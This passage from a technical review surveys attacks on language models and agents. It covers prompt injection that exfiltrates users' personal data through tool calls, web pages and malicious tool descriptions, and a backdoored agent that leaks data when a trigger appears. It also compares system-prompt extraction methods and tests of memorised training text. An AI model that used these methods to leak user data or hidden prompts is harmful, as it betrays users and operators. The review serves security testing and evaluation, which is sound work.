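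The last two columns count only conversations in which the agent made a valid call. Over all conversations, LeChat therefore sent about 41% of the personal details with the optimised string and 21% with the written instruction. ChatGLM sent about 58% with the second optimised string and 19% with the written instruction. The first optimised string triggered the tool in 96% of the conversations, but the agent always sent a fragment of the string itself, so testers should check what an agent sends as well as whether it makes the call.

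These results come from a single attempt at each of the 25 conversations, so one conversation changes a rate by four percentage points. Fu and colleagues also overstate their result on LeChat when they report a precision of about 80%. They measured 79.8% on the open model they ran themselves, but 70.4% on LeChat.

Optimisation improved the attack much more on some models than on others. In a broader test, the strings had to make the agent send keywords from general conversations. On the open Mistral model, a written instruction produced a valid call 86% of the time and the best optimised string 90%. On the open ChatGLM model, written instructions ranged from 0% to 64% and optimised strings from 84% to 92%. On Mistral, the main benefit of optimisation was concealment, because a user who pastes in the optimised string cannot tell what it does.

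Fu and colleagues reported the problem to Mistral on 9 September 2024. Four days later, Mistral stopped LeChat from displaying images from external addresses, which the attack had used to send data out, and the researchers confirmed that the fix worked. The change blocked that route but did not make the model less likely to follow an attack string. ChatGLM's developers had begun work on a fix when the paper appeared in October.

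The same data exfiltration route had existed in other products. Microsoft had closed it in Bing Chat and Anthropic in Claude, according to *Anthropic Claude Data Exfiltration Vulnerability Fixed*, a post on the security blog Embrace The Red. The security firm PromptArmor later found it in HuggingChat, Hugging Face's chat application, and reported it in December 2025. The firm published its findings after receiving no response. Its attack used a malicious instruction on a web page rather than an optimised string.

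### Agent attacks since Imprompter

Most later attacks on agents do not use gradients from the target model. Rall, Bauer and colleagues (2025), in *Exploiting Web Search Tools of AI Agents for Data Exfiltration*, gave an agent a web search tool and a company knowledge base containing one secret. They hid instructions in a web page that the user asked the agent to summarise. They made many versions of these instructions by rewording, translating or encoding one hand-written template. An attack succeeded if the secret reached the researchers' server.

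Attack success rates ranged from 72.4% on xAI's Grok 4 to 0.0% on OpenAI's GPT-5 nano and gpt-oss-120b. Larger models were not consistently safer. The 70-billion-parameter version of Hermes 4 failed 6.0% of the time and the 405-billion-parameter version 0.1%, but the larger of two Qwen 3 models failed more often than the smaller one (28.3% against 8.2%). Rall and colleagues tried each version of the instructions once, so a persistent attacker might do better. They also tested no optimised strings, so a score of 0.0% does not show that a model would resist one.

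Gao and colleagues attack an agent's long-term memory through a malicious tool. Services commonly keep each user's memories separate, which stops one user from reading another's, but an agent may include a user's stored details in its requests to outside tools. Gao and colleagues found that GCG could not both control the model and retrieve memories precisely, so they split the two jobs. The tool first plants an instruction that stays in the agent's memory, and the tool's later replies contain only text that steers retrieval.

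On agents running GPT-5 mini, this extracted 80.0% of the stored records when users could trigger the tool without limit and 47.0% with 20 triggers, so separating users' memories does not protect them from a tool the agent itself calls. The final attack uses no gradients.

*ContextLeak* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) puts the attack in a tool's name and description, which the agent reads when deciding which tool to use. The attacker uses reinforcement learning on simulated users to train a language model to write the descriptions, much as PLeak optimises on shadow prompts. A description earns a reward if the agent chooses the tool and passes the user's private context to it. Training updates the weights of the model that writes the descriptions, but the attacker needs no access to the target agent's weights or gradients.

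ContextLeak targets the user's request, the conversation history and the list of installed tools. Jia and colleagues report that it still works when the victim's agent runs a different model from the one used in training. They also found the defences they tested inadequate. Detectors that look for explicit malicious instructions can miss these descriptions, and models fine-tuned to resist such attacks often became worse at choosing legitimate tools.

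*Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (Zhang and Pei, 2026) describes an attack that changes the agent's weights instead of its input. The attacker fine-tunes the agent so that, when a conversation contains a hidden trigger, the agent looks up the user's stored data and sends it out in what appears to be an ordinary search. Scanning the agent's input for optimised strings would find nothing, because the harmful behaviour is in the model.

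Researchers still use gradient search to test how well models resist injected instructions. *LongPIBench* (2026), a benchmark of prompt injection in long inputs, uses GCG to represent optimisation-based attacks. One version of GCG optimises the injected text for each input separately, and the other looks for a string that works across many inputs. Both need the target model's weights.

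## Whether gradient search matters against closed services

Outsiders cannot compute gradients for a closed model because the company keeps the weights private. They have to run the search on an open model and then try the resulting string on the closed one. The search is useful only if that string makes the closed model leak more than an ordinary request does, since anyone can type a request without running a model.

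### Why some strings transfer

An attacker optimises a string as a sequence of tokens but sends it as text. If the target model has a different tokenizer, it splits the text differently, so a 12-token string may become 17 tokens, few of which the search chose. Any effect that depended on one of the lost tokens disappears. For example, Geiping and colleagues found glitch tokens in their Llama 2 strings, but another model's vocabulary may not contain those tokens, or the model may treat them as ordinary words.

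Other features still work with a different tokenizer. Words for "repeat" or "above", unclosed brackets and fragments of code occur in every large model's training data, and chat models have learned similar responses to them. Some models have also trained on other models' output. Zheng and colleagues found that 11 of 41 commercial models named the wrong developer, and took this as a sign that text from other companies' models had entered the training data. Such models may share weaknesses, though the study did not test that.

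Gradient search lowers the loss on the shadow model, and it can do so by exploiting either a quirk of that model or a meaning that all models share. A string that relies on a quirk may not work on the closed service. The attacker can reduce this reliance by optimising the string on varied shadow prompts. Hui and colleagues found that strings optimised on prompts with worked examples usually extracted simpler prompts too, while the reverse often failed. Using several shadow models at once should also penalise a string that depends on one of them.

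### What a second and third model add

Hu and colleagues tested this with MARAGE, their attack on retrieved documents. MARAGE keeps one shared sequence of embedding vectors. At each step it finds the nearest tokens in each model's own vocabulary, computes each model's gradient at those tokens, scales the gradients to the same size and adds them up. The models can therefore have different tokenizers, but their embeddings must be the same length so that the gradients can be added. All five models in the main experiments have embeddings of length 4,096. The target model's embeddings can be any length because it only receives text.

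Hu and colleagues optimised on web pages, then tried to extract biology abstracts from models that the search had not used. The table gives the share of abstracts that the target reproduced in full.

| Target | Llama 3 Instruct alone | With GPT-J | With GPT-J and OPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, without chat training | 71.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-2-7B, without chat training | 45.5% | 100% | 100% |
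| Vicuna-7B | 40.5% | 65.5% | 68.0% |
| Vicuna-33B | 45.5% | 62.5% | 67.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 49.0% | 59.5% | 62.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 87.5% | 100% | 100% |

The second model brought most of the gain, and the third added at most 4.5 percentage points. Part of the gain may come from extra attempts rather than joint optimisation, because MARAGE produces one string for each model in the search. Hu and colleagues attribute the good result on Mistral to combining what the different strings extracted. Two independent attempts that each succeed 40.5% of the time would together succeed about 65% of the time, which is almost exactly the figure for Vicuna-7B.

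Extra attempts cannot so easily explain the result on Llama 2, where the same calculation predicts about 70% but the attack reached 100%. Hu and colleagues point out that GPT-J, like this version of Llama 2, was not trained to follow instructions, so including it in the search may have produced a string suited to such models. Optimising a separate string on each model and pooling the results would show how much the shared search contributes. All the targets are open models with 7 to 33 billion parameters, so the experiment only simulates an attack on a closed service.

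### The test on Poe

The best evidence that gradient-found strings work on live services comes from Hui and colleagues, who attacked 50 applications on the chatbot platform Poe. Their method, PLeak, recovered 34 system prompts exactly (68%) by combining the replies to several queries. The best handwritten prompts recovered 10 (20%), and GCG adapted to the same goal recovered 4 (8%). With 50 applications, the 68% figure has a margin of error of about 13 points, so chance does not explain the gap. The scoring also favoured the rival methods.

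GCG did poorly and PLeak did well, though both use gradients, so access to gradients was not enough. The string also had to work on prompts and models it was not optimised on, and PLeak's strings did so far more often. PLeak's strings for live chatbots stay close to ordinary English, which may be why they transferred, since a string that works through its meaning depends less on one model's tokens.

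Two features of the test limit how far the result extends. The researchers needed the original prompt to score an exact match, so they could test only applications whose prompts they could read, and a developer who leaves a prompt readable has little reason to protect it. The test also dates from 2024, and companies have since replaced or retrained most of their models.

A later test by Trend Micro supports the same conclusion, with less detail. *PLeak funktioniert für viele LLMs* (2025) reports that strings optimised for the Llama family also worked on Mistral models, and that PLeak succeeded against closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The test used only five system prompts, all written by the company, which is too few to estimate a success rate. Trend Micro also sells security products, but the result is some evidence that the strings still transferred a year after the Poe test.

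### The case for simply asking

Unlike an optimised string, a plain request to repeat the text above has the same meaning for every chat model, whatever its tokenizer, because developers train them all to follow instructions in ordinary language. An attacker can write one without a shadow model or a graphics processor, and it looks like something a customer might write. Rall and colleagues, who attacked agents through hidden instructions on web pages, write that the cryptic suffixes of gradient methods are "not really used in practice".

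Plain requests also succeed often. Promptfoo's *Black-Box System Prompt Leakage in Real-World LLM Applications* summarises a study of 1,200 applications on six commercial platforms. Queries sent through the ordinary interface made 1,064 (89%) leak prompt content, with rates from 81.0% to 93.5% across the platforms. *You Can’t Steal Nothing* (2025) describes a simple attack that extracted system prompts from applications running on GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. *PSM*, a paper about protecting prompts, presents 50 strong attack queries for testing defences, which combine a request to repeat the instructions with a request to reformat them. Together, the queries extracted prompts from several models, including GPT-4o, almost every time.

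These rates are much higher than the 20% that handwritten prompts achieved on Poe, but they aren't directly comparable because leaking "prompt content" can mean a few sentences, while Hui and colleagues required the whole prompt. Handwritten attacks may have improved since 2024, or the later studies may have set an easier test. Two studies compare the methods on the same targets with the same measure, which is necessary to determine which leaks more.

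### Attacks written by a trained model

*LeakAgent* (Nie, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses feedback from the target's replies instead of the gradient, so it doesn't need the target's weights. It trains a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters to write attacks, using reinforcement learning. In each round, this model writes a prompt of 15 to 64 tokens, and the target, which has been given a known system prompt, answers it. A program scores the answer, and the score is used to update the attacking model.

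LeakAgent gives its attack model partial credit for near matches, because most early attempts copy none of the secret and a reward for exact matches only would give the model no signal to learn from. It slides a window the length of the secret along the reply, counts the word edits needed to match the secret at each position, and keeps the best score, so text around a good copy lowers the score only slightly. A bonus for attacks unlike earlier successful ones keeps the model from repeating the same attack.

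The researchers trained on 88 role descriptions and tested on 58 others, splitting them by similarity so that near-duplicates did not fall on both sides. They ran each of the five best attacks ten times on each test prompt. The table gives average scores on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Target | PLeak | Handwritten prompts | PromptFuzz | LeakAgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | about 0.1 | 0.57 | 0.25 | 0.72 |
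| Llama 3.1 70B | about 0.1 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Mistral 7B | about 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.66 | 0.81 |
| GPT-4o | – | 0.47 | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o mini | – | 0.31 | 0.39 | 0.64 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | – | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.53 |

PromptFuzz starts from handwritten attacks, has a language model mutate them at random, and keeps the ones that work. It slightly beat LeakAgent on the largest Llama model and nearly matched it on Claude. All the scores are optimistic because Nie and colleagues kept the best of the repeated replies, which a real attacker could not have picked out.

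PLeak's low scores are surprising because it was the only method in the table that used gradients, and it had full access to the open models' weights. Nie and colleagues attribute the scores to the models being newer than those in the original PLeak experiments. That may be part of the explanation, but Hu and colleagues found that PLeak's strings made Llama 3 8B, a close relative, copy 65.0% of biology abstracts in full. Role descriptions are usually shorter than those abstracts, so they should be easier to copy. Models may be more resistant to revealing system prompts than retrieved documents, or the search may have been badly configured. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations, so it is weak evidence that gradient search fails on newer open models.

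Nie and colleagues also attacked 12 popular applications in OpenAI's GPT Store. PLeak succeeded on 2, the handwritten prompts on 9 and LeakAgent on all 12. The conditions were unequal, because PLeak's strings had to transfer from Llama 3.1 8B, while LeakAgent had trained against OpenAI's GPT-4o. A customer without OpenAI's weights would face the same inequality, though. The judging is a bigger problem because nobody had the original prompts. Outside researchers decided whether each extracted text was related to the application, so a plausible invention would pass.

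Attacks in readable language also weaken when transferred to another model. When Nie and colleagues moved attacks from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4o, the scores of the three automated methods fell by 37.7% on average, and LeakAgent's fell by 26.4%. Attacks moved from closed to open models lost only 14.1% on average, and some became stronger. The researchers suggest that an attack that overcomes strict safety training works easily on a model with less of it. They left PLeak out of this test because it had performed badly even without transfer.

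LeakAgent can also extract training data. It was tested on OLMo, an open model whose training data anyone can search. Of 20,000 queries, 5.9% produced text that matched the training data, compared with at most 0.1% for handwritten patterns. LeakAgent is first trained to find any passage that the model tends to leak, and then to concentrate on that passage. The published examples all concern Amazon's cloud services, so the 5.9% may include many copies of the same few texts.

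### PLeak against recent products

*Just Ask*, by Zheng and colleagues, is the other study that compares the approaches on the same targets, and it includes more recent systems. Its attacker is a coding agent with a fixed list of 28 tactics. Half are single requests, such as asking the model to reflect on its guidelines or to present them in another format. The other half are conversations that build up to the request over several turns. After each attempt, the agent updates a score for each tactic:

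score = r + c · √(ln N / n)

Here r is the tactic's success rate so far, n is the number of times the agent has tried it, N is the total number of attempts, and c is a constant set to √2. The second term favours tactics that the agent has tried only a few times. Suppose that after 12 attempts, one tactic has succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and another in 1 of 2. Their scores are about 1.3 and 2.1, so the agent tries the second tactic next, although its success rate is lower. With a limit of 20 attempts per model, there is little data for the rule to use, and 85% of the models passed on the first attempt anyway.

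Asking a model once to describe itself succeeded with 33 of the 41 commercial models. The other 8 needed a longer conversation, and one OpenAI coding model took 11 turns. Closed models took 4.8 turns on average, open models 2.4 and community-modified versions 1.3. Success meant only that a model's answers agreed with one another, so these figures show how readily models describe themselves and are weaker evidence about leaked text.

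The controlled comparison is stronger evidence. Zheng and colleagues gave four models the same known system prompt of 1,168 tokens and allowed each method three attempts. They then attacked five commercial coding and search assistants, giving their agent 15 attempts. Raccoon is a catalogue of handwritten extraction requests. The figures measure semantic similarity to the reference prompt.

| Target | PLeak | Raccoon | *Just Ask* |
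|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.77 | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| Gemini Flash | 0.55 | 0.94 | 0.81 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| GPT-4o | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Gemini CLI | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| Codex CLI | 0.37 | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| Cursor Agent CLI | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Perplexity Sonar | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.68 |
| Copilot CLI | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.67 |

The handwritten catalogue beat PLeak on all nine targets. On Claude Sonnet 4, an agent that just asked, with no list of tactics, scored 0.80 in three attempts, higher than every method in the table. Further requests did not raise its score. The agent with the tactics overtook it at five attempts, with 0.87, and reached 0.89 at ten.

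Zheng and colleagues' comparison is the most direct test of gradient-found leaking strings on recent products, but it has several limits. They do not name the surrogate model on which they optimised PLeak's strings, and how well the strings transfer depends heavily on that choice. Their single test prompt was about six times as long as the longest type of prompt in PLeak's original experiments. Li and colleagues saw semantic similarity scores of up to 0.74 for reconstructions with no key terms, so PLeak's 0.45 on GPT-4o may mean that it recovered nothing. None of the comparison's scores measures how many words were copied. The newest model that Zheng and colleagues identify by version is Claude Sonnet 4, from 2025. None of these studies tests whether a gradient-found string can extract a whole system prompt word for word from a closed model of 2025 or 2026.

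### Agents, and "gradients" made of words

Li and colleagues (2026) examine targets on which plain requests fail. Their attack, ExtraHerO, starts from a template of the parts a system prompt usually has, such as a role, tools, rules and an output format. One language model writes a question to the target. Another reads the reply, fills in the template and notes what is still missing to guide the next question.

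Li and colleagues call this note a "text gradient". If the target were the dentist's chatbot from the scoring example, a note might read "The discount limit is known, but not who handles complaints." A true gradient is calculated from the target model's weights, whereas a language model writes this note using only the target's reply, and its opinion may be wrong. ExtraHerO is therefore a black-box attack, as is T-GPS, a rival method that uses the same term. Who could carry out a "gradient-based" extraction attack depends on which kind of gradient the researchers mean.

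The notes can also mislead the attack. If they keep suggesting the same direction while the reconstruction keeps gaining new words, ExtraHerO treats those words as probably invented and starts a different line of questions.

For the chatbot test, Li and colleagues gave GPT-4o 150 system prompts of increasing complexity, from short personas to long commercial prompts. ExtraHerO recovered 30.9% of the key terms on average. The best rival, a simple attack from *You Can't Steal Nothing* that asks the model to continue from the usual opening of a system prompt, recovered 20.0%. However, the simple attack reproduced more of the actual wording, with a BLEU score of 11.3 out of 100 against 5.0 for ExtraHerO. An attacker who wants the wording rather than just the rules might therefore do better with that single request.

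The gap was wider on six agents that operate phones, web browsers and desktop computers. An attacker sees only such an agent's actions, such as the text it types into a page, not its full reply. Li and colleagues displayed their questions on a web page that the agent visited. A direct request recovered no key terms from any agent. ExtraHerO recovered between 4.0% and 76.9%, depending on the agent, and most of its output was paraphrase.

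Simply asking is not always enough, but the method that did better here also did not use the model's weights. Li and colleagues did not compare it with a gradient search. Such a search would be possible in principle, since Fu and colleagues optimised strings that made an agent write a chosen tool call, and typing text into a page is a similar action. The results are also less current than their date suggests, because GPT-4o came out in 2024.

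### What access to the weights adds

Gradient search helps most clearly when the attacker has the target model's weights. MARAGE extracted most of the texts from Llama 3, and PLeak did the same on Llama 2, while handwritten requests extracted about a tenth in each test. Testing these models with only plain requests would have suggested that they leak little.

Gradient search matters for commercial services as well as laboratory models, because a commercial service may run an open model. Of the 41 commercial targets in *Just Ask*, 23 were open models and 6 were community versions of them. An attacker who identifies such a model can download it, or a close relative, and optimise a string on it without relying on transfer between unrelated models. The operator can run the same search first, and should treat the result as a realistic threat as well as a worst case.

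Against models whose weights are private, the evidence favours natural-language requests over gradient search. PLeak won clearly on Poe in 2024, then lost to handwritten requests on the GPT Store and on every target in *Just Ask*. These losses are stronger evidence about PLeak than about gradient search in general, because none of the comparisons used the stronger optimisers of 2026 or tried strings from several shadow models against a closed service. Either might narrow the gap, but would still have to beat an attack that takes only a few messages. An operator whose product runs on a closed model will therefore learn more from testing a varied set of plain and model-written requests than from trying a suffix made for another model, and the failure of such a suffix is no evidence that the prompt is safe.

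## Measuring memorised training text with short prompts

A publisher may want to know whether a model has memorised a passage from one of its books, or a company may want to know whether a model has memorised a customer's email. The usual test is to give the model the beginning of the text and check whether greedy decoding produces the rest.

This test can miss stored text, because greedy decoding departs from the passage if the model ranks even one of the passage's tokens second. A developer can also add a system prompt that forbids quotations, which stops the model from completing the passage but leaves its weights unchanged. An optimised prompt can overcome both problems, but the tester then has to work out how much of the passage came from the prompt.

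### Tuning a prompt to raise or lower extraction

In *Controlling the Extraction of Memorized Data from Large Language Models via Prompt-Tuning*, Ozdayi, Peris and colleagues (2023) used gradients to strengthen the completion test. They worked with GPT-Neo, a family of open models trained on a public text collection called the Pile. They placed a soft prompt, a sequence of trainable vectors, before each 50-token opening. Keeping the model's weights fixed, they adjusted the vectors on 14,000 training passages to lower the loss on the next 50 tokens, then tested the soft prompt on 1,000 other passages.

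Given only the opening, the 1.3-billion-parameter model reproduced 45.0% of the continuations under greedy decoding. Adding a soft prompt of 100 vectors raised this to 54.3%. For the 125-million-parameter model, the rate rose from 16.9% to 25.8%.

Ozdayi and colleagues kept the test passages out of the soft prompt's training, so the prompt could not contain them. However, some continuations are easy to guess, and the soft prompt may have made the model better at guessing similar text. The researchers tested no passages from outside the model's training data, so the 54.3% mixes memorised text with text the model could have predicted anyway.

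Ozdayi and colleagues also trained a soft prompt to reduce extraction. They adjusted the prompt to lower the loss as usual, but raised the loss whenever it fell below a chosen level. A single vector cut the extraction rate of the larger model from 45.0% to 1.0%, while its perplexity on new text rose from 9.2 to 10.8. A company can add such a vector to every request, but the memorised passages stay in the weights. The researchers tested this defence only against plain openings, since an attacker with the weights could leave the vector out.

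### The adversarial compression ratio

Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression*, proposed a test that does not depend on the beginning of the passage. They count a training text as memorised if some prompt shorter than the text makes the model output it exactly. Their measure is the adversarial compression ratio (ACR):

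ACR(M, y) = |y| / |x*|, where x* is the shortest prompt x for which M(x) = y

Here y is the text, |y| is its length in tokens, and M(x) is what the model M produces from the prompt x under greedy decoding. For a 24-token sentence, the ratio is 4 if the shortest prompt that produces it has 6 tokens, and 0.8 if that prompt has 30 tokens. The definition allows any threshold, and Schwarzschild and colleagues used 1 in their experiments.

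The limit on prompt length excludes prompts that contain the whole text and ask the model to repeat it. Schwarzschild and colleagues argue that if a few tokens produce a longer passage, the model must have stored the passage in its weights.

Nobody can check every possible prompt, so the MiniPrompt algorithm estimates the shortest one that makes the model output the target text. It starts with five random tokens and runs GCG for up to 200 steps, stopping as soon as the model outputs the text. After a success, it tries again with one token fewer, and after a failure, with five more tokens and 20% more steps. The search ends when MiniPrompt has already ruled out the next length or when that length would be no shorter than the best prompt so far.

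Suppose GCG can find a prompt for a 20-token sentence only if the prompt has at least 8 tokens. MiniPrompt fails at 5, succeeds at 10, 9 and 8, and fails at 7. The next length would be 12, longer than the 8-token prompt it has already found, so it stops and reports a ratio of 20/8, or 2.5. GCG may have missed a shorter prompt, so the true ratio can be higher. For models with fewer than 7 billion parameters, the search took from a few minutes to about ten hours per text on one GPU.

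Schwarzschild and colleagues tested the measure on the Pythia models, which were also trained on the Pile. The table shows the results for the 1.4-billion-parameter version.

| Text | Average ACR | Share with ACR above 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Famous quotations | 1.17 | 47% |
| The same quotations, paraphrased by ChatGPT | 0.68 | 11% |
| Wikipedia sentences from the training data | Between quotations and news | Some |
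| News sentences from November 2023, after training | Below 1 | 0% |
| Random tokens | Below 1 | 0% |

Larger Pythia models compressed more of the quotations. Replacing GCG with a random search that uses no gradients produced slightly longer prompts but the same pattern. The researchers concluded that the method is robust against false positives, because it never compressed text from outside the training data.

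The paraphrases weaken that conclusion. Schwarzschild and colleagues take the drop from 47% to 11% as a sign that ACR measures memory of exact wording. But 11% of the paraphrases still passed, even though ChatGPT wrote them and most were probably not in the training data in that form. Some may have stayed close enough to the original wording for the model's memory of it to help, and others may have been easy to predict. The compressed Wikipedia sentences raise a similar doubt, because the published example is a stock description of a historic building in Indianapolis. A model trained on thousands of such entries could write most of it if given the building's name.

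*Beyond the Black Box*, a survey of research on language models, still presents ACR as a practical way to assess whether developers comply with rules on data use.

### How many bits a prompt can carry

The main objection to ACR is that the search can put information about the text into the prompt. A prompt of 14 tokens can carry about 210 bits, because each token chosen freely from a vocabulary of 32,000 carries about 15. A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question, and 15 such answers can pick out one option from 32,768.

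Ordinary sentences need far fewer bits per token because much of each sentence is predictable. A token with probability p takes −log₂ p bits to specify, so a token with probability 1/2 takes one bit and one with probability 1/16 takes four. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) traces this link to Claude Shannon's 1950 observation that better models of English compress text into fewer bits. On unseen text, Ozdayi and colleagues measured perplexities of 15.7 for the smaller GPT-Neo model and 9.2 for the larger, which correspond to about 4.0 and 3.2 bits per token.

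A 25-token sentence at 4 bits per token contains 100 bits of information. If a 14-token prompt makes the model produce it, the ratio of sentence length to prompt length is 1.8, which is above the threshold of 1, so the sentence counts as memorised. But the prompt can hold about 200 bits, twice the information in the sentence, so the model might have supplied only a general knowledge of English.

More generally, a prompt can in principle carry the whole text whenever the ratio is below 15 divided by the number of bits per token of text:

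| Kind of text | Bits per token | Ratio up to which the prompt has room for the whole text |
|---|---|---|
| Random tokens | 15 | 1 |
| Ordinary text, smaller GPT-Neo model | 4.0 | about 3.7 |
| Ordinary text, larger GPT-Neo model | 3.2 | about 4.7 |

The first row shows why random strings were bound to pass the check by Schwarzschild and colleagues. Of all the strings of a given length, shorter prompts can produce at most about one in 32,000, so a sample of 100 random strings would almost never include one of these, whatever the model had memorised. The check therefore provides no evidence that ACR avoids false positives on ordinary sentences.

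The news sentences are a better check because prompts shorter than the sentences were possible in principle. At 4 bits per token of news text, a prompt could encode text almost four times its own length, yet GCG never found a prompt shorter than its sentence. The prompts it found therefore conveyed less than a third of the information they could hold. Language models are not built to decode arbitrary codes, and GCG tries only a tiny fraction of the possible prompts.

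However, how much information a prompt conveys to the model depends on the optimiser. A stronger optimiser than GCG, such as the best ones in *Claudini*, should find shorter prompts for every text, including texts the model has never seen. A threshold of 1 may therefore be safe for GCG on Pythia but unsafe for a better optimiser or a model that is easier to steer.

### An earlier case of prompts that supplied the answer

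Researchers had met this problem before with AutoPrompt, which used trigger words to make a model complete statements such as "Dante was born in …". AutoPrompt optimised the words on some facts and tested them on others, so it seemed that a correct answer had to come from the model rather than from the trigger words.

Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021) tested that assumption in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*. They developed OptiPrompt, a method that optimises continuous vectors instead of words. They tested it on BERT, an early Google model that fills in missing words, using a benchmark of 41 relations such as place of birth and native language. BERT answered 48.6% correctly with OptiPrompt, 42.2% with AutoPrompt and 31.1% with handwritten prompts. Zhong and colleagues then replaced BERT's weights with random numbers to erase what it had learned, and ran the methods again.

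| Method | Trained BERT | BERT with random weights |
|---|---|---|
| OptiPrompt | 50.8% | 19.9% |
| AutoPrompt | 44.6% | 0.0% |

These figures differ slightly from the benchmark results because Zhong and colleagues used a smaller set of facts for this comparison. OptiPrompt got correct answers from an untrained network by learning which answers were common. In the benchmark, Antarctica is the right answer to 72% of the questions about continents, so a prompt that always produces "Antarctica" scores well on them even if the network has stored no geographical facts.

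AutoPrompt's prompts did use this shortcut on trained BERT, despite scoring zero on the random network. For six of the relations, they made BERT give the most common answer more than 95% of the time. Zhong and colleagues think AutoPrompt scored zero because the random network was too hard for it to optimise. A control gives false reassurance if the search fails for a reason unrelated to the shortcut.

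They also separated the facts that a model could guess from the examples used to optimise the prompt. AutoPrompt beat handwritten prompts by 26.7 percentage points on these facts and by only 2.4 points on the others, so most of its apparent gain may have come from patterns in the examples. ACR is more exposed to this problem because MiniPrompt optimises the prompt on the same text it is testing.

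### A quotation the model could not have seen

Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, ran the ACR procedure on the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023. For a text that was certainly new to the model, they chose a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made during the 2026 NBA Finals, about being allowed to imagine the worst and then having to act. For comparison, they used the hockey player Wayne Gretzky's well-known line about missing every shot you don't take.

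| Quotation | Could be in the training data | Length in tokens | Prompt length in tokens | ACR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gretzky | Yes | 17 | 14 | 1.21 |
| Brunson | No | 23 | 22 | 1.05 |

Both ratios exceed 1, so both quotations count as memorised under the published threshold. However, the prompts were more than long enough to encode the text themselves. At 4 bits per token, Brunson's remark takes about 92 bits to encode, and a 22-token prompt can carry about 330 bits.

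The search used some of that room to include several of the remark's own words in the Brunson prompt. GCG does not prevent this, and Cooper and colleagues found the same overlap in many of their prompts, although not in the one for Gretzky. The first example from Schwarzschild and colleagues, a four-token prompt for the opening of Hamlet's speech, also includes the target's words "to be".

Cooper and colleagues suggest correcting for reused tokens by replacing the prompt length |x*| with |x*| + λo, where o is the number of tokens that the prompt shares with the text and λ is the weight given to each. With λ = 1, two shared tokens would lower Brunson's ratio to 23/24, below the threshold. They have not validated this version, and it would miss prompts that hint at a word without containing it, for instance through a synonym or a translation.

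The experiment used a looser definition of success than the original procedure, which checks the output exactly. Cooper and colleagues required the tokens of the remark to have a geometric mean probability of at least 0.9. For 23 tokens, this guarantees only about a 9% chance that sampling produces the whole remark, and greedy decoding could still get a token wrong. The result therefore shows that a ratio above 1 can occur for unseen text under this criterion, but not that the original procedure would have compressed the remark.

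Cooper and colleagues changed the criterion because the published code did not reliably apply its own. The code checks whether each token of the text ranks first given the correct earlier tokens, and stops the search as soon as they all do, so the right token often leads by a tiny margin. Real generation performs the same calculation in a slightly different order, and the rounding differences can change a token. In 16 runs on two versions of Llama 2, 11 of the prompts that the code marked as successful did not produce the text under greedy decoding. Cooper and colleagues do not claim that the published ACR figures contain this error, but anyone using the code should generate the output and compare it with the text.

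They also criticise the controls. Schwarzschild and colleagues ran random strings and news sentences only on Pythia, although they also reported results for Llama-2-7B-Chat and Phi-1.5, a small Microsoft model. News sentences are also a poor comparison for famous quotations, which tend to be short and balanced and may therefore be easier to elicit. One basketball remark shows that a ratio above 1 does not prove memorisation, but it cannot show how often unseen quotations pass.

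### Matched controls

*Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models* (2025) defines memorisation as recalling a training text better than learning the language alone would allow. Measuring it therefore requires an estimate of how well the model would do without having seen the text. Retraining the model without the text would be the most direct way to get this estimate, but it is too expensive for a large model. Cooper and colleagues instead run the same procedure on the same model with matched controls, which are texts of the same kind that the model cannot have seen.

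The controls should resemble the tested text in source, format and length, and the tester should use the same model, decoding method and way of choosing prompts for all of them. The procedure gives each text a score, such as its probability or its ACR. The p-value of the tested text s is then

p(s) = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high as s) / (N + 1)

where N is the number of controls. Suppose a tester runs MiniPrompt on one famous quotation and 99 quotations first published after the model's training. If none of the 99 has a ratio as high as the famous one, the p-value is 1/100, or 1%. If four do, it is 5/100, or 5%.

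The formula works because, if the model had never seen the famous quotation and the quotation were otherwise like the controls, it would be equally likely to take any place in a ranking of all 100 texts. It would have a 1% chance of ranking first and a 5% chance of ranking in the top five, whatever the distribution of the scores. Ties count against the tested text, which matters for ACR because short texts often have the same ratio.

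The number of controls limits the strength of the claim. With 99 controls the p-value can never fall below 1%, and a claim at the 0.1% level needs at least 999. If a tester checks 100 quotations at the 1% level and none were in the model's training data, about one will still pass by chance. With the simplest correction, keeping the chance of any false claim across all 100 below 5% would take 1,999 controls. At MiniPrompt's worst case of ten hours per text, those controls would occupy one GPU for more than two years. The tester can reuse them for every candidate of the same kind, and most searches are faster, but computing time is still an obstacle to testing ACR in this way.

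Comparison with unseen text also accounts for prompts that contain the target text. Cooper and colleagues gave a chat version of OLMo 2, an open model with 32 billion parameters and public training data, the openings of Wikipedia articles and asked it to repeat them. It reproduced 70.1% of the openings from its training data and 70.6% of those written later. Because the two rates are nearly equal, the high rate is not evidence of memorisation, and no separate rule against such prompts is needed. Similarly, if a strong optimiser finds short prompts for unseen quotations, their compression ratios rise, and the tested quotation needs a higher ratio to count as memorised.

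A larger test shows how much an uncorrected result can overstate memorisation. Cooper and colleagues gave the base version of the same model 50 tokens from each of 5,000 Wikipedia passages in its training data and checked whether greedy decoding produced the next 10 or 50 tokens. They repeated the test with 5,000 passages from Wikipedia entries dated 2024, after the training data ends.

| Length of the continuation | Training passages reproduced | Rate for the controls |
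|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.84% |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.04% |

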